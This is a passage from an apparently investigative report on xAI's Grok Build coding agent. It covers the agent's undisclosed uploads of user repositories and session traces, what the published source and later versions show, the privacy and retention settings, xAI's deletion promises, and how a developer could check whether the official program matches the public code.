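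Most of this machinery seems to have been in a package called `xai-data-collector`. Its files included `queue.rs`, `storage_client.rs` and `file_access_tracker.rs`, the last of which presumably recorded the files the agent opened. Another file's name referred to a circuit breaker, a mechanism that stops a program from retrying endlessly when a service fails. The package also had its own `gcs.rs`, separate from the one in `xai-grok-shell` that Willison described.

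Willison's reading covers two of the old files. For the rest, there are three weaker sources: a second post by the software vendor Hyrax, *Grok Build's SSH Key Theft* (2026); an article by the Chinese edition of InfoQ, a news site for software developers, republished by Huxiu as *马斯克连夜开源Grok Build，但84万行代码里还留着上传用户整个代码库的痕迹* (2026); and the October audit by The Stochastic Parrot.

| Name from July | Likely function | In the published code |
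|---|---|---|
| `upload/gcs.rs` in `xai-grok-shell` | Writes to Google Cloud | Present, according to Willison |
| `upload/trace.rs` in `xai-grok-shell` | Uploads session traces | Present, but the session upload returns a fixed error, according to Willison |
| `upload/turn.rs` and `upload/manifest.rs` in `xai-grok-shell` | Upload data after each turn and list the files | Present, according to Hyrax alone |
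| `xai-data-collector` | Queues and sends the data | Present, according to Hyrax; InfoQ mentions an upload queue without naming the package |
| `after_codebase.tar.gz` | Archive of the project after a turn | Unknown |
| `disable_codebase_upload` | Remote switch for repository uploads | Absent in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot |

Hyrax's list deserves little weight. Hyrax lists files as part of the published source, but they are the same files that cereblab had extracted from the program, with the same shorthand for four of them, `{gcs,turn,trace,manifest}.rs`. The post's sources include cereblab's analysis and several news and company sites, but not the repository. Hyrax probably copied the names and assumed that the files had survived. They may have, and Willison confirmed two of them, but the post is not independent evidence for the others.

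InfoQ's remark is more useful because it comes from a description of what xAI had built for itself. The article lists a file watcher, a circuit breaker and an upload queue among the code's infrastructure, so parts of the old collector plausibly remained under some name. But a coding agent might also use an upload queue for usage statistics, or for pictures that a user attaches to a prompt, rather than for repositories.

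Unlike a Git bundle, the archive `after_codebase.tar.gz` could have held files that Git ignores, and cereblab's captures left open whether it did. If the published code still creates the archive, a reader could settle the question by checking which files it includes. If xAI removed that code before publishing, the best remaining evidence is the old program.

### The October search

The Stochastic Parrot searched a later public version (commit 2bdd1d6) and found no match for `disable_codebase_upload` or "git bundle". It also found that the session upload still returned the fixed error. That last result agrees with Willison's reading in July, which is some reason to take the other two seriously. But the site's AI models produced the report, and no human appears to have published the same search.

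If the first result is right, a client compiled from that version would ignore the switch that xAI used in July, because a program has to contain a setting's name to look it up. xAI is unlikely to have kept the repository upload while removing the means of stopping it. It could have renamed the switch, but the simpler explanation is that the upload was no longer in the public code by October.

The search for "git bundle" is less informative. A Rust program normally starts another program by giving its name and each instruction as separate pieces of text, so code that created a bundle could contain "git", "bundle" and "create" without the phrase "git bundle". The search would also have missed the older archive format.

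Anyone can download the repository and repeat both searches in about a minute. A better check would also search for `after_codebase`, the name of the storage bucket and the endpoint `/v1/storage`. It would include the 15 July version too, because the code's absence in October does not show whether it was there on the day of the release.

### Whether xAI could switch the uploads back on

InfoQ wrote that Grok Build still contained the upload code and that only a server-side switch kept it off, so xAI could in theory restore the function without updating the client. Hyrax made the same claim. According to Huxiu's summary at the top of InfoQ's article, a hard-coded error disables the code instead, so xAI could turn it on again remotely. That cannot be right, because a remote setting has no effect on an error that the function always returns.

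The claim is correct for version 0.2.93, and anyone who still has that version depends on xAI leaving the setting alone.

For a client compiled from the published code, the claim is wrong about session records sent through `upload_session_state()`. Whether it is right about repository uploads depends on the version. It was probably wrong by October, if The Stochastic Parrot's search was accurate, but nobody has shown whether it was right or wrong for the version of 15 July. Willison saw code that could write to Google Cloud but did not describe a path from a server setting to a repository upload.

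Most users install xAI's ready-made program, so findings from the published code apply to them only if the program matches that code. A hard-coded error also gives them limited protection, because Hyrax notes that Grok Build updates itself by default. xAI would have to release a new version to restore a function it had removed, but many users would receive that version without doing anything. A person who compiles the program from a fixed copy of the source and turns off automatic updates avoids both the remote switch and the silent update.

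### Why the history cannot date the upload feature

The `git blame` command shows the commit, date and author for each line of a file. For the first public version of `gcs.rs`, it would trace every line to the single commit of 15 July, which gives only the date of publication and the name of an automated account.

Version 0.2.93 lists `f00f96316d4b` as its source commit, but yage.ai did not find that commit in the public history. Readers therefore cannot compare the code from before and after the complaints to see what xAI changed. So they cannot tell whether `upload_session_state()` worked until July, or had already been returning an error while another function produced the archive that cereblab found.

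Someone who has kept Grok Build installers since the launch in May could run `strings` on each one to find the first release that contains names such as `xai-data-collector`. That could date the upload feature to within a few days or weeks, but it would not show who wrote it or why they wanted whole repositories.

### Later versions

Within a day of the release, on 16 July, xAI updated the public code to a version labelled 0.2.101, as Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026) recorded. The first version was labelled 0.1.220-alpha.4, a lower number than the 0.2.93 that cereblab had tested. It is more likely that someone forgot to update the first label than that xAI first published code from before the incident, because the changes Tech Dev Notes lists for that day are small. Most of them revise the build instructions and the documentation on automatic updates, or split the settings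 screen's code into several files. The number of packages in the project's lockfile stayed the same.

A new copy of the code on 28 July changed the `/privacy` command to open a settings page. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026), the command does not affect telemetry or `trace_upload`. The trace setting was therefore still in the code almost two weeks after the release, although Willison had found the session upload disabled. It may have controlled some other kind of trace, or xAI may not have removed it. The same copy added support for team-managed configuration on the client's connection to xAI's chat server, so remote settings remained part of the design, as is normal for business software.

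xAI also tightened the rules for what the agent may do. One change concerned the sandbox and "leader" mode, in which sessions share a process. Tech Dev Notes reports that the client now refuses this mode when a user asks for a sandbox profile, and runs the tools inside its own process instead. The reason is probably that a shared process could act outside the restrictions the user had asked for.

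According to Tech Dev Notes, the documentation for version 1.0.3 in August said that choosing "Always allow" for a dangerous command covers only that exact command. Approving the deletion of one folder, for example, does not approve the deletion of another. Permissions that a user grants during a session normally apply only within the current repository.

Version 1.0.4 added ways to secure the external OpenTelemetry stream, including certificates that let the client and the collector verify each other's identity (Tech Dev Notes). These options help companies that collect their own telemetry and do not change what xAI receives. Tech Dev Notes reported that another update that month added consent configuration and screens, but did not say what users would be consenting to.

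xAI's GitHub page listed 10 September as the date of the latest update at one point that month. Brethof AI, which checked its facts on 15 October, wrote that the company refreshes the public copy every few weeks. By then the program had reached version 1.0.52. The October readings are the latest detailed ones, so whether xAI has touched the remaining upload code since then is unknown.

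## The privacy settings and the promise to delete the data

A company that makes a coding agent can receive a user's code without keeping it, for example by deleting it as soon as the model has answered. It can also keep the code for years without training models on it. In July 2026 both xAI and its critics often failed to distinguish between receiving, keeping and training on code. Grok Build's settings made these easy to confuse, because several settings with similar names controlled different things.

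| Control | Who sets it | Stops sending? | Stops storage? | Stops training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" | The user, on grok.com | No | xAI has not said so | Yes, under xAI's policy |
| `/privacy` | The user, in Grok Build | No | Yes, according to xAI | Yes, according to xAI |
| Zero data retention | A team's administrator | Not the model channel; repository uploads untested | Yes, according to xAI | Yes, if xAI keeps nothing |
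| Server-side flags | xAI | Yes, for repositories and session traces | Only by stopping the upload | Only by stopping the upload |
| Local options | The user or an employer | Yes, for repositories and session traces | Only by stopping the upload | Only by stopping the upload |

None of these controls stops Grok Build from sending prompts, or the files the agent reads, to the model. To keep that data from xAI, a user has to connect Grok Build to a different model.

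### "Improve the model"

This switch is in the data settings on grok.com, outside Grok Build. According to cereblab, xAI's consumer policy allows the company to use people's data to improve its models and lets them opt out. The opt-out applies only to future data, so turning the switch off in July did not withdraw anything sent in May or June.

cereblab had turned it off before the run that produced the complete Git bundle, and the upload went ahead anyway. The Next Web described the switch as one that was supposed to prevent transmission and did nothing. That isn't quite fair, since the policy cereblab describes concerns training. The Hacker News was more accurate in treating training and sending as two different controls. Whether the switch did its actual job of keeping code out of training is something nobody can test from a user's computer.

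### The `/privacy` command

When xAI answered its critics on 13 July, it told individual subscribers to use this command. *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, a post by Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI agents, describes the command as a fix that xAI shipped after the complaints. The command was probably older, because wetlink, who recommended it on the 13th, was running version 0.2.93, which predates the complaints. Another commenter under cereblab's analysis, Dhravya, examined the program with Claude Code and reported that the command changes a setting called `codingDataRetentionOptOut`.

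cereblab tested the command with the proxy and found, in words that Arize quotes, that it "does not change what leaves your machine". It changed one flag on the user's account, while session traces went on uploading in full. That last detail is hard to reconcile with cereblab's six retests on 13 July, which showed no storage requests at all. The `/privacy` test may have come before xAI's servers switched the uploads off, or the traces may have taken another route.

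Dhravya thought the setting governed training, and cereblab thought it governed retention. xAI's later labelling suggests that both were right. Until 28 July, users typed `/privacy opt-in` or `/privacy opt-out`. Since then, the command has taken no arguments and opens a settings row called "Coding data, retention, and training", as Tech Dev Notes recorded, so a single choice covers both. The row is locked on team accounts and wherever zero data retention is on, and no one except possibly a team administrator can change it.

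xAI added an explanation of the command to its security FAQ on the same day, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). That was 15 days after it had told angry users to run it. The FAQ also introduced a consent screen. In the October version, SpaceXSI's *Security* (SpaceXSI being the company's newer name for itself), the screen asks users to let the company keep data "to improve the product and model". A user who would share traces to help fix bugs, but not to train a model, apparently has no way to agree to only one of them. xAI does not explain there what happens if someone closes the screen without answering, or whether agreeing could restart repository uploads.

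### Zero data retention

Zero data retention, or ZDR, applies to a whole team. Tech Dev Notes preserved a copy of xAI's enterprise documentation from 28 June, two weeks before the incident. According to that copy, requests from ZDR organisations reach the model through a separate service identity that skips logging. The prompts and code still leave the user's machine, and the customer relies on xAI not to store them.

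A team administrator can now turn on ZDR in xAI's console, where the company offers that option. SpaceXSI advises most customers against it because it disables features that need stored data, such as batch processing. Each API response includes a header showing whether ZDR is on, so a customer can check the setting but not what xAI actually stores. Without ZDR, xAI keeps API requests and responses for 30 days in case it needs to investigate abuse, then automatically deletes them.

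The Chinese translation of xAI's 13 July statement seemed to exempt everyone who uses Grok Build with an API key from data storage. In The Hacker News' English version, API-key use only "respects ZDR", which prevents storage only if the team that owns the key has turned ZDR on. Otherwise, the 30-day rule presumably applies.

xAI also wrote that it had respected ZDR since launch. cereblab tested consumer accounts, so those captures neither support nor contradict this. A capture from a ZDR team using the July version would at least show whether the program sent repositories from there too.

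### Options on the user's own machine

Users can't set xAI's server-side flags, but they could turn off the uploads locally, in the configuration file `~/.grok/config.toml` or with environment variables, which are named values that a program reads from the terminal session it starts in. A user named tomholford posted a list of options under cereblab's analysis, and wetlink tested the main ones:

- `disable_codebase_upload = true`, in the file's `[harness]` section, stops repository uploads.
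- `trace_upload = false` under `[telemetry]`, together with `telemetry = false` under `[features]`, stops session traces.
- The environment variables `GROK_TELEMETRY_TRACE_UPLOAD=false` and `GROK_TELEMETRY_ENABLED=false` also stop session traces.

At first wetlink reported that Grok Build silently ignored the two trace settings in the file, and warned that they created false confidence. The report was wrong because the test had run in a terminal where the environment variables were already set, and those override the file. In a clean terminal, according to the log, the program took its trace setting from the file and turned the uploads off. wetlink posted a correction the same day.

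In the corrected order, an environment variable overrides the configuration file, which overrides xAI's servers. If the file turns traces off and the servers turn them on, they stay off. If an environment variable turns traces on, Grok Build sends them even if the file turns them off.

The repository option is stronger than this order implies. When wetlink used environment variables to force uploads on, the program still skipped the repository and queued nothing. The option seems to work as a veto at the end of the upload process. *Grok Build CLI's Context-Sending Behavior* (Hanks, 2026) quotes a Hacker News commenter who found a matching message in the program, "Codebase upload skipped: disabled by config".

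According to the June documentation, employers can use a file called `requirements.toml` to override settings from environment variables, users' own files and the server. xAI recommends the file for disabling telemetry on company machines. wetlink's order of precedence does not cover it, so this claim relies on xAI's documentation.

The local options have weaknesses. Environment variables set in a script that starts Grok Build have no effect when someone starts the program directly. An automatic update can also change what an option does. wetlink therefore published a test script to run after each update. The script reports a failure if it observes nothing, because the test itself may not have worked.

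These options still mattered in the autumn. Version 1.0.20, released on 4 September, changed how the program finishes uploading traces at the end of a turn, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026). When Grok Build runs unattended, it now allows at least about 150 seconds on exit for pending uploads. The release notes do not show whose traces it sends or suggest that it sends whole repositories. On 20 October, version 1.0.65 began to honour "any value" of a setting that disables telemetry, according to Releasebot's *Grok Build Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Before then, some users may have thought they had turned telemetry off when the program had not recognised the value they entered.

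### Whether xAI respected a choice to disable uploads

Willison preserved the longest extract from xAI's posts of 15 July, which includes the sentence "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." cereblab's capture with the "Improve the model" setting off seems to contradict this claim.

Both claims can be true if, as CyberInsider understood it, xAI meant people who had disabled uploads in Grok Build itself, while "Improve the model" is a website setting about training. wetlink's tests support this reading, because the local options worked in version 0.2.93, which cereblab had captured.

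The reading fits `/privacy` less well, although xAI had recommended that setting two days earlier. If the company meant that command, "data upload" was the wrong term, and it could truthfully claim only that it did not keep the data it received. xAI has not said which setting it meant.

Even if the sentence is true, it applies to few people, because users had to know about the upload before they could turn it off. cereblab found no description of the upload in the install script or the quickstart guide, but did not search all of xAI's documentation. wetlink found the two trace settings in a guide that comes with the program, so a careful reader could have turned off at least the traces.

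Musk made a broader claim in a post that Gergely quotes: "Your privacy settings are always respected." This is harder to defend, because someone who had turned off the only privacy switch they knew about would probably not expect their repository to be uploaded to a storage bucket.

### The new default from 12 July

xAI's admission on 15 July that it had retained data by default fits the captures. Hanks had already suspected as much from the June documentation, which promised only ZDR organisations that xAI would store nothing after a session. Outsiders cannot check whether retention has been off by default since 12 July, because that depends on xAI's servers.

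The 12 July date for turning retention off is a little odd, because on 13 July xAI was still telling subscribers to run `/privacy` to turn it off themselves. Whoever wrote that post may not have known about the change, or xAI may have made the change later and applied it to data received since the 12th. Subscribers still had a reason to run the command, because xAI said it would also delete their earlier data.

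It is unclear whether the default was still in place in October. The consent screen suggests that xAI keeps nothing until the user agrees. But the same FAQ says that people without ZDR can "disable code data retention", which suggests that retention may already be on, and it does not state the default. The promise does not cover "Build mode" on grok.com, a separate service for making apps in the browser. xAI keeps chats and sessions from that service so that users can return to their projects.

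### The comparison with other coding tools

xAI's boldest claim on 15 July was that Grok Build now "goes beyond other major coding products to protect user privacy". For individual subscribers it has some basis, provided that xAI really keeps nothing by default.

Several rivals have looser defaults. In March, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train on prompts, outputs and code snippets from users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. Arize read the other companies' documentation in July and found that OpenAI may train on what people on individual ChatGPT plans do in Codex unless they opt out, and that Cursor may store and train on code when its Privacy Mode is off. Anthropic lets Claude Code users choose at setup whether to allow training. It keeps consumer data for 30 days if they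 refuse and for up to five years, in de-identified form, if they agree.

Business customers would notice much less difference. GitHub exempts its Business and Enterprise plans from the change. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company has not trained on API data without the customer's permission since March 2023, though its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses. xAI's API works much the same way.

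OpenAI and Anthropic also offer zero data retention, with exceptions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's 30-day retention for two of its models was a much wider exception. xAI's FAQ lists no such exceptions, so its zero data retention promise is stronger as written.

xAI's comparison covers only storage and training. It leaves out what each tool sends in the first place, and Grok Build had just done worse than the others on that. Some rivals' users can also get similar protection by changing a setting. Cursor's Privacy Mode, for example, is free, and according to Arize it stops Cursor from training on users' code.

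### What xAI had advertised

The Next Web reported that xAI had marketed Grok Build with the claim that "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". If xAI made that claim, it was false. The Next Web does not say where the claim appeared, and no original has been found.

The June documentation, however, says that a session begins with the program assembling the prompt and file contents locally, then sending them over an encrypted connection to xAI's servers. The same page says that the agent's tools run locally and that the session history is stored on the user's machine. Someone may have stretched statements like these about local operation into a claim that no code was sent, though that is a guess.

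xAI did use the phrase "local-first", but the known examples date from 15 July and refer to running Grok Build with the user's own model.

The documentation's omissions are easier to establish. Its description of a session doesn't mention uploading a repository. It lists the server that received the Git bundles as handling model requests and settings. It lists Google's storage address only as a backup source for downloading the program, but cereblab saw parts of a large repository being uploaded there. A network administrator who relied on that list would not have known about the uploads. Hanks found no mention of the uploads in xAI's launch announcement either.

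### The promise to delete everything

On 13 July, Musk promised to delete all uploaded data. "Zero anything whatsoever will remain," he wrote, as Axios reported. xAI's posts two days later were less clear. In one passage xAI wrote of "all retained data deleted", which suggests the deletion was finished, but in another it wrote "we are deleting" the data. The posts also referred to "coding data", which may not include the usage statistics that Grok Build had sent.

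The client's published code cannot show whether xAI deleted the data as promised, because the repositories went to a storage bucket that users cannot open. Even if the client could request a deletion, its code would show only the request. Copies may exist elsewhere, such as in backups or on the computer of an engineer investigating a fault. If xAI trained a model on any of the uploaded code, which nobody has shown, deleting the files would not change the model.

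The way xAI stored the files may have made it harder to delete a single user's data. The storage addresses were based on file contents and contained the word "dedup", so xAI probably kept only one copy of identical files from different users. If so, deleting one person's data after they ran `/privacy` would require xAI to check whether another user's snapshot included each file. Musk's promise would be simpler to carry out, because xAI could delete everything in the bucket.

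An outside audit would give the best evidence of whether xAI had deleted the data. Auditors with access to the bucket, the backups and the access logs could look for remaining copies and check whether anyone had opened the files. Deletion records from the storage service would show what xAI deleted and when, but not whether someone had copied it first.

xAI could also notify the people affected and list the repositories it had held. They would have to take the company's word for the deletion, but they could check the list. wetlink's log recorded queued snapshots from four repositories, so a notice that named only one would raise an obvious question.

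xAI is not known to have done any of this by early December 2026. cereblab described the deletion as not yet confirmed, and The Next Web and Arize both noted that there had been no independent audit. The October FAQ does not mention the deletion. There is still no public count of affected users, and no official explanation of why the tool uploaded whole repositories. Gergely guessed that a few engineers had wanted to make debugging easier. The bucket's name, which refers to session traces, fits that guess, but Gergely also argued that nobody needs a project's Git history for debugging.

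The coverage reports no regulatory investigation or lawsuit over the uploads, although a regulator could be making inquiries in private. The closest thing to an official record is the OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in the intergovernmental organisation's incident database. The entry has no legal force, and the OECD notes that the database does not represent its official views.

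### Why users still had to replace their credentials

A password still works after xAI deletes its stored copy. If anyone copied it while xAI stored it, they can use it until its owner changes it. There is no evidence that anyone did, but xAI has not disclosed how long it kept the data or who could read it, and changing a password is usually much easier than dealing with a break-in.

The Hacker News advised users to replace every credential in a file the agent had read, in any file Git tracked, or anywhere in the project's history, including those deleted from the current files long ago. Removing credentials from the history now would not help, because the uploaded copy already contains them. Owners also have to cancel the old credentials, since creating new ones may leave the old ones working.

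Anyone who started Grok Build in their home directory should also replace their SSH keys and any passwords stored there, as a precaution. Source code and customer records can't be replaced, so their owners depend entirely on xAI having deleted the uploaded copies.

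## Whether the published code is the program people install

Most people who use Grok Build have never compiled it. The install command in SpaceXAI's README downloads a prebuilt program from the company's site rather than from the public repository. Downloading it this way does not show whether xAI built the program from the published code.

### From source code to an installed program

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, which a processor can run but a person can barely read. The result also depends on the compiler version, the versions of outside libraries, and the build options. In Rust, a single option can include or leave out a whole function. The company then signs the finished file and puts it on a download server. Any of these steps can make the installed program differ from the published code, by accident or on purpose, and someone who reads only the source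 will not see the difference.

xAI's own process evidently differs from the one it offers the public. The README tells outsiders to build with Cargo, while the errors Elliot Arledge ran into pointed to Bazel. Two build tools can turn identical source into different files even if the programs behave the same way.

The simplest link between a program and its source is the name of a commit, a saved state of a repository. Git calculates the name from the files, author, date, message and previous commit, and people usually shorten it to the first 7 to 12 characters. Anyone who has the commit can recalculate the name, so it reliably identifies one exact set of files. But the commit name a program displays is just text that the build process wrote into it. A company could write the wrong name or change the files before compiling them.

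A company signs a program with a secret key that only the company should have. If the operating system finds the signature valid, the program came from the holder of the key and nobody has altered it since it was signed. A company can sign any program, including one whose source no outsider has seen. yage.ai points out that the signature on the macOS version of Grok Build proves that xAI distributed the program, but not which public commit it corresponds to.

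A reproducible build lets anyone compile the published source and get a file that matches the company's distributed file byte for byte. If the two files match, nobody has to trust the company's claim about which source it used. A mismatch proves much less, because the time of compilation, a folder name on an engineer's computer or the digital signature can change the file even if the source is the same. Developers who want reproducible builds have to set every such detail to a constant value or remove it, and publish the complete build instructions.

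A build attestation is easier to provide but requires more trust. It is a signed statement, normally from the service that ran the build, that records the commit used and the hash of the resulting file. Users can compare that hash with the hash of the file they downloaded. A match shows that their file is the one the service recorded as built from that commit. The attestation is of little use if someone has broken into the service, or if users cannot open the repository containing the commit.

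### The check on version 0.2.102

Shortly after the release, yage.ai downloaded the official macOS program, version 0.2.102, and found that it reported commit `ab5ebf69acec`. That commit was not in the public repository and differed from the one in `SOURCE_REV`, the file that shows which version of xAI's private codebase the public copy came from.

A commit from xAI's private codebase would be missing from the public history even if the published files were identical, so its absence alone is weak evidence that the code differs. A commit's hash depends on its author, date and predecessor as well as its files, so copying the files into a new repository produces a new hash.

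The mismatch with `SOURCE_REV` is more informative, since both names should refer to the private codebase. If both are accurate, xAI built the program from one state of its code and published another. An ordinary difference in versions could explain this. Tech Dev Notes recorded that the public code was labelled 0.2.101 on the evening of 16 July, one version behind the program that yage.ai examined, and a newer version would normally come from a later commit.

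yage.ai did not treat the mismatch as a sign that anyone had tampered with the official program, and it isn't one. The two states could differ by one line or by thousands, and only someone with access to the private codebase can find out which.

The published repository lacks the commit for version 0.2.93, the version cereblab tested. This is not a sign of tampering, since copying the code into a new repository would explain the absence.

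yage.ai also listed what the repository lacked in July. There was no release tag, a label that marks a commit as the source of a particular version. Nor was there a complete recipe for a reproducible build, an attestation, or a public build service whose logs outsiders could read.

### Whether xAI has closed the gap since

No announcement or review up to mid-October mentions xAI adding release tags, reproducible builds or attestations. This is only moderate evidence that xAI hasn't added any, because a tag takes seconds to create and few people would write about it. Brethof AI's October review, for example, did not discuss how the official program relates to the public code.

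The repository provides some of what a reproducible build needs. It specifies the exact version of the Rust compiler, 1.93.0 in one copy that Tech Dev Notes described. A lockfile fixes the versions of outside libraries, and a tool called DotSlash downloads set versions of some build programs. An outsider would still need the source of the official version and the options xAI uses to build it.

Version numbers cannot replace tags. On 30 July xAI published a single copy with the changes from both 0.2.115 and 0.2.116, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src dd04f397b1d0* (2026), so 0.2.115 probably never had a public copy of its own. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5163763e703c* (2026) records a 15 August update to the public code that left the version at 1.0.4, so at least two public commits carry that number. The next day's update changed the version to 1.0.5, according to Tech Dev Notes'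 *Grok Build Src 9fabadea800f* (2026).

By autumn the official program was changing much faster than the public code. Version 1.0.20 came out on 4 September and version 1.0.65 came out 46 days later, on 20 October. xAI may have skipped some numbers, but if it updates the public copy only every few weeks, as Brethof AI reported, most official versions have no public copy with the same number. People who want to read the source of the version they installed will often have to read that of a nearby version instead.

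### Eklund's test of version 0.2.99

A difference between the published code and the installed program could matter for the repository uploads. After xAI switched the uploads off from its servers, the upload code stayed in the program even in later updates, according to Gergely, who pointed readers to an analysis by Wes Eklund. The Hacker News mentioned an analysis of version 0.2.99 with the same result but did not name the analyst.

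Eklund reportedly tested whether that code still worked by using a proxy to reverse the flag in the settings that xAI's servers sent to the program. Version 0.2.99 then tried to upload again, and only his data retention setting stopped it.

In version 0.2.99, the upload code ran as soon as the setting changed. This is stronger evidence than finding the names of upload functions in a file, because a program can contain code that it never runs. For users on that version who had not opted out of retention, xAI could probably have restarted the uploads without releasing an update.

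The part about the retention setting is harder to reconcile with cereblab's earlier finding that `/privacy`, which controls retention, did not change what left the machine. xAI may have changed how the setting worked between the two tests, or the setting may have blocked the upload Eklund triggered but not the traffic cereblab was watching. If xAI's servers rejected the data, rather than the program holding it back, some of it might already have left the computer.

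Eklund most likely ran the test just before the release. The flag was in place by 13 July, and The Hacker News described the analysis of version 0.2.99 in a report that covers that day's events but does not mention the code's publication. The version number is also consistent with this timing, since the public code was labelled 0.2.101 on 16 July.

The test therefore provides no direct evidence about the published code or later official versions. The fixed error that Willison found does not contradict the test result, because that error blocks only session records. xAI may have removed the repository upload from the official program shortly after 0.2.99, or only from the public copy. Repeating Eklund's test on a later official version would be the best way to find out which, but none of the coverage reports that anyone has done so.

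### How a developer could compare the two programs

To check whether the official program uploads files that the published code would not, a developer would first choose a public commit, preferably one with the same version number as an official release, and record its hash and the contents of `SOURCE_REV`. They would then compile it with the command in the README, which produces a program called `xai-grok-pager`.

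Next they create a small test repository with a different marker in each of several places:

- a file that the prompt will ask the agent to read
- a committed file that the agent has no reason to open
- a file that they commit and then delete, so that it survives only in the history
- a file that Git ignores

The last of these would cover a case that cereblab did not test. The deleted file would show whether an upload includes the project's history.

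They then send the program's traffic through an intercepting proxy and run two prompts. One asks only for the reply "OK", and the other asks the agent to summarise the first file. The second prompt tests the setup, because the marker from that file should appear in the requests to the model. If it doesn't, the proxy is missing traffic and a clean result can't be relied on.

A plain-text search of the recorded requests can miss the markers because Git compresses the files in a bundle. The developer therefore has to unpack every large upload, as cereblab did by cloning the captured bundle. They also have to record traffic from the whole computer, since version 0.2.93 used a separate process for uploads and sent parts of a large repository straight to Google. If a later version refused the proxy's certificate, which 0.2.93 accepted, the developer would see only the destination and approximate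 size of each transfer. A large upload from a repository that the agent has not read would still be suspicious.

Finally, they repeat everything with the official program, using the same account, settings and prompts but a fresh copy of the test repository. The table shows how to interpret markers from files the agent did not read.

| Compiled program | Official program | What the result shows | What it does not show |
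|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | No markers | Neither program uploaded those files during the test | That the programs are the same, or that neither could upload the files under other settings |
| No markers | Markers | The official program uploads files that the compiled one left alone | That the code differs, unless both programs received the same server settings |
| Markers | No markers | The published code can upload the files | That the official program lacks the same code |
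| Markers | Markers | Both programs upload the files, and the code responsible should be in the public repository | That the rest of the two programs matches |

A marker in the traffic proves that the file left the computer, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the file stayed there, because the program may upload files only on some accounts, in larger repositories or after a longer session.

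Repeating the test provides limited assurance. If a program uploaded the repository in a random 10 per cent of sessions, there would still be about a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of seeing no upload in six runs. It would take 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If xAI chose accounts rather than sessions, any number of runs on the same account could miss the upload.

### Changing flags and automatic updates

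The developer should also save the settings that xAI's servers send during each run, because a change in them can stop an unchanged program from uploading, as it did in July. xAI changed a setting between 10 July and 16 July, the day after the release. A developer who tested the official program on the first date and a compiled one on the second could have concluded that the published code was safer, even though the new setting could explain the difference.

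Running the programs at the same time does not completely solve this, because a server can send different settings to different versions. The developer can use the proxy to give both programs the same reply, and can change that reply to permit uploads, as Eklund did. Permitting uploads tests what each program can do as well as what xAI currently has it do. If only the official program then tries to upload the repository, the difference is almost certainly in the program.

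That method works only for settings the developer knows about. xAI could rename a flag or add another condition, and the altered reply would then have no effect. The published code shows which settings a compiled program looks for. The developer can also run `strings` on the official program and search for names that the public code no longer contains. The Stochastic Parrot found no `disable_codebase_upload` in the public code in October. If an official program from the same period still contained the name, it might still include the repository upload, though the name could also be a harmless leftover.

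Automatic updates can also spoil the comparison by replacing the program between two runs. The developer should calculate the SHA-256 hash of each program before and after testing, and publish the hashes with the results. cereblab did this for version 0.2.93, which lets others confirm that they have the same file.

Setting the environment variable `GROK_DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` to 1 turns off Grok Build's automatic updates. According to Tech Dev Notes, setting it to 0, "false", "off", "no" or an empty value counts as not setting it, so updates stay on.

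Even a careful comparison quickly becomes outdated. A new version number appeared almost every day in the autumn, so a user who accepts automatic updates would soon be running a program that the developer had not tested. The result would still apply to anyone who kept the tested file, but server settings could change what that file does.

For a user who mainly wants to run code that other people can read, it is simpler to compile the published code and never install the official program. At least one fork, `digi-grok-build`, compiles the code instead of downloading xAI's program, according to its description in skp1995's Hacker News thread. Someone who downloads a compiled program from a fork is relying on the fork's developer, instead of xAI, to have built it from the published code.

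### How Codex links its releases to its source

Official versions of OpenAI's Codex, whose client was public long before Grok Build's, are much easier to trace to their source code. A script called *rust release* builds them. It first checks that it is working from a release tag, such as `rust-v0.134.0`, and that the number in the tag matches the version number in the source. If either check fails, the script stops. Someone with version 0.134.0 can therefore use the tag to find the public commit for that release.

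The tags also let readers see what changed between releases. The notes for version 0.134.0, reproduced in GitClear's *Codex*, list the changes and link to a comparison with 0.133.0. Someone who found an unwanted upload in a new version of Codex could search such a comparison for the code responsible. With Grok Build, they could only compare two bulk copies from xAI and hope that the official version was close to one of them.

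OpenAI has added signatures and attestations to Codex. The notes for version 0.47.0, also on GitClear, list code signing for the macOS program. In September 2025, OpenAI automated publication through npm, a service many developers use to install Codex, and pointed users to a "Provenance" badge (OpenAI, 2025). The badge links to an attestation that identifies the source commit and the build that produced the package.

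Rao (2025) added signatures to the Linux version that December in *feat: linux codesign with sigstore*, explaining that Linux has no central authority for checking signatures like those for Windows and macOS. Rao chose Sigstore, which lets a project sign its programs without keeping a long-term secret key that could be stolen. Someone who took over the build process could still misuse that process.

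These records do not make the build reproducible, so Codex users still have to trust the service that compiles the program. But they can identify the code that OpenAI says it used, and the npm package has an attestation that supports this claim.

xAI cannot get the same benefit just by adding an attestation to its current process. The statement would name a commit in the private codebase, which outsiders cannot read. xAI would first have to build its official program from the public repository. A cheaper step would be to publish and tag a copy of the source for every official version, which would tell users what to read but still leave them to trust xAI that it was the right code.

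## How the release was received as a transparency measure

Hardly anyone objected to xAI publishing the code. Commentators disagreed about whether anyone should now trust the tool and how much credit the company deserved, given that it published the code only after cereblab had exposed the uploads.

### Willison, Gergely and Ashley

Willison wrote that xAI had released the code "presumably to try and regain trust from their users". He searched the repository and was sharing his notes on Hacker News about four hours after the release reached the site. He noted that part of the upload code was still present but seemed to be disabled, which xAI had not mentioned. A traffic capture could have shown that the uploads had stopped, but not that the code still contained a function that always returned an error.

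Gergely called xAI's speed over the previous 24 hours "impressive execution" and everything before that "amateur hour". He thought xAI had acted because it had been caught and feared losing business customers. In his view the company could rebuild trust, but it would probably need years without a security incident. It would also have to show that it cared about ordinary developers as much as about enterprise clients with zero data retention.

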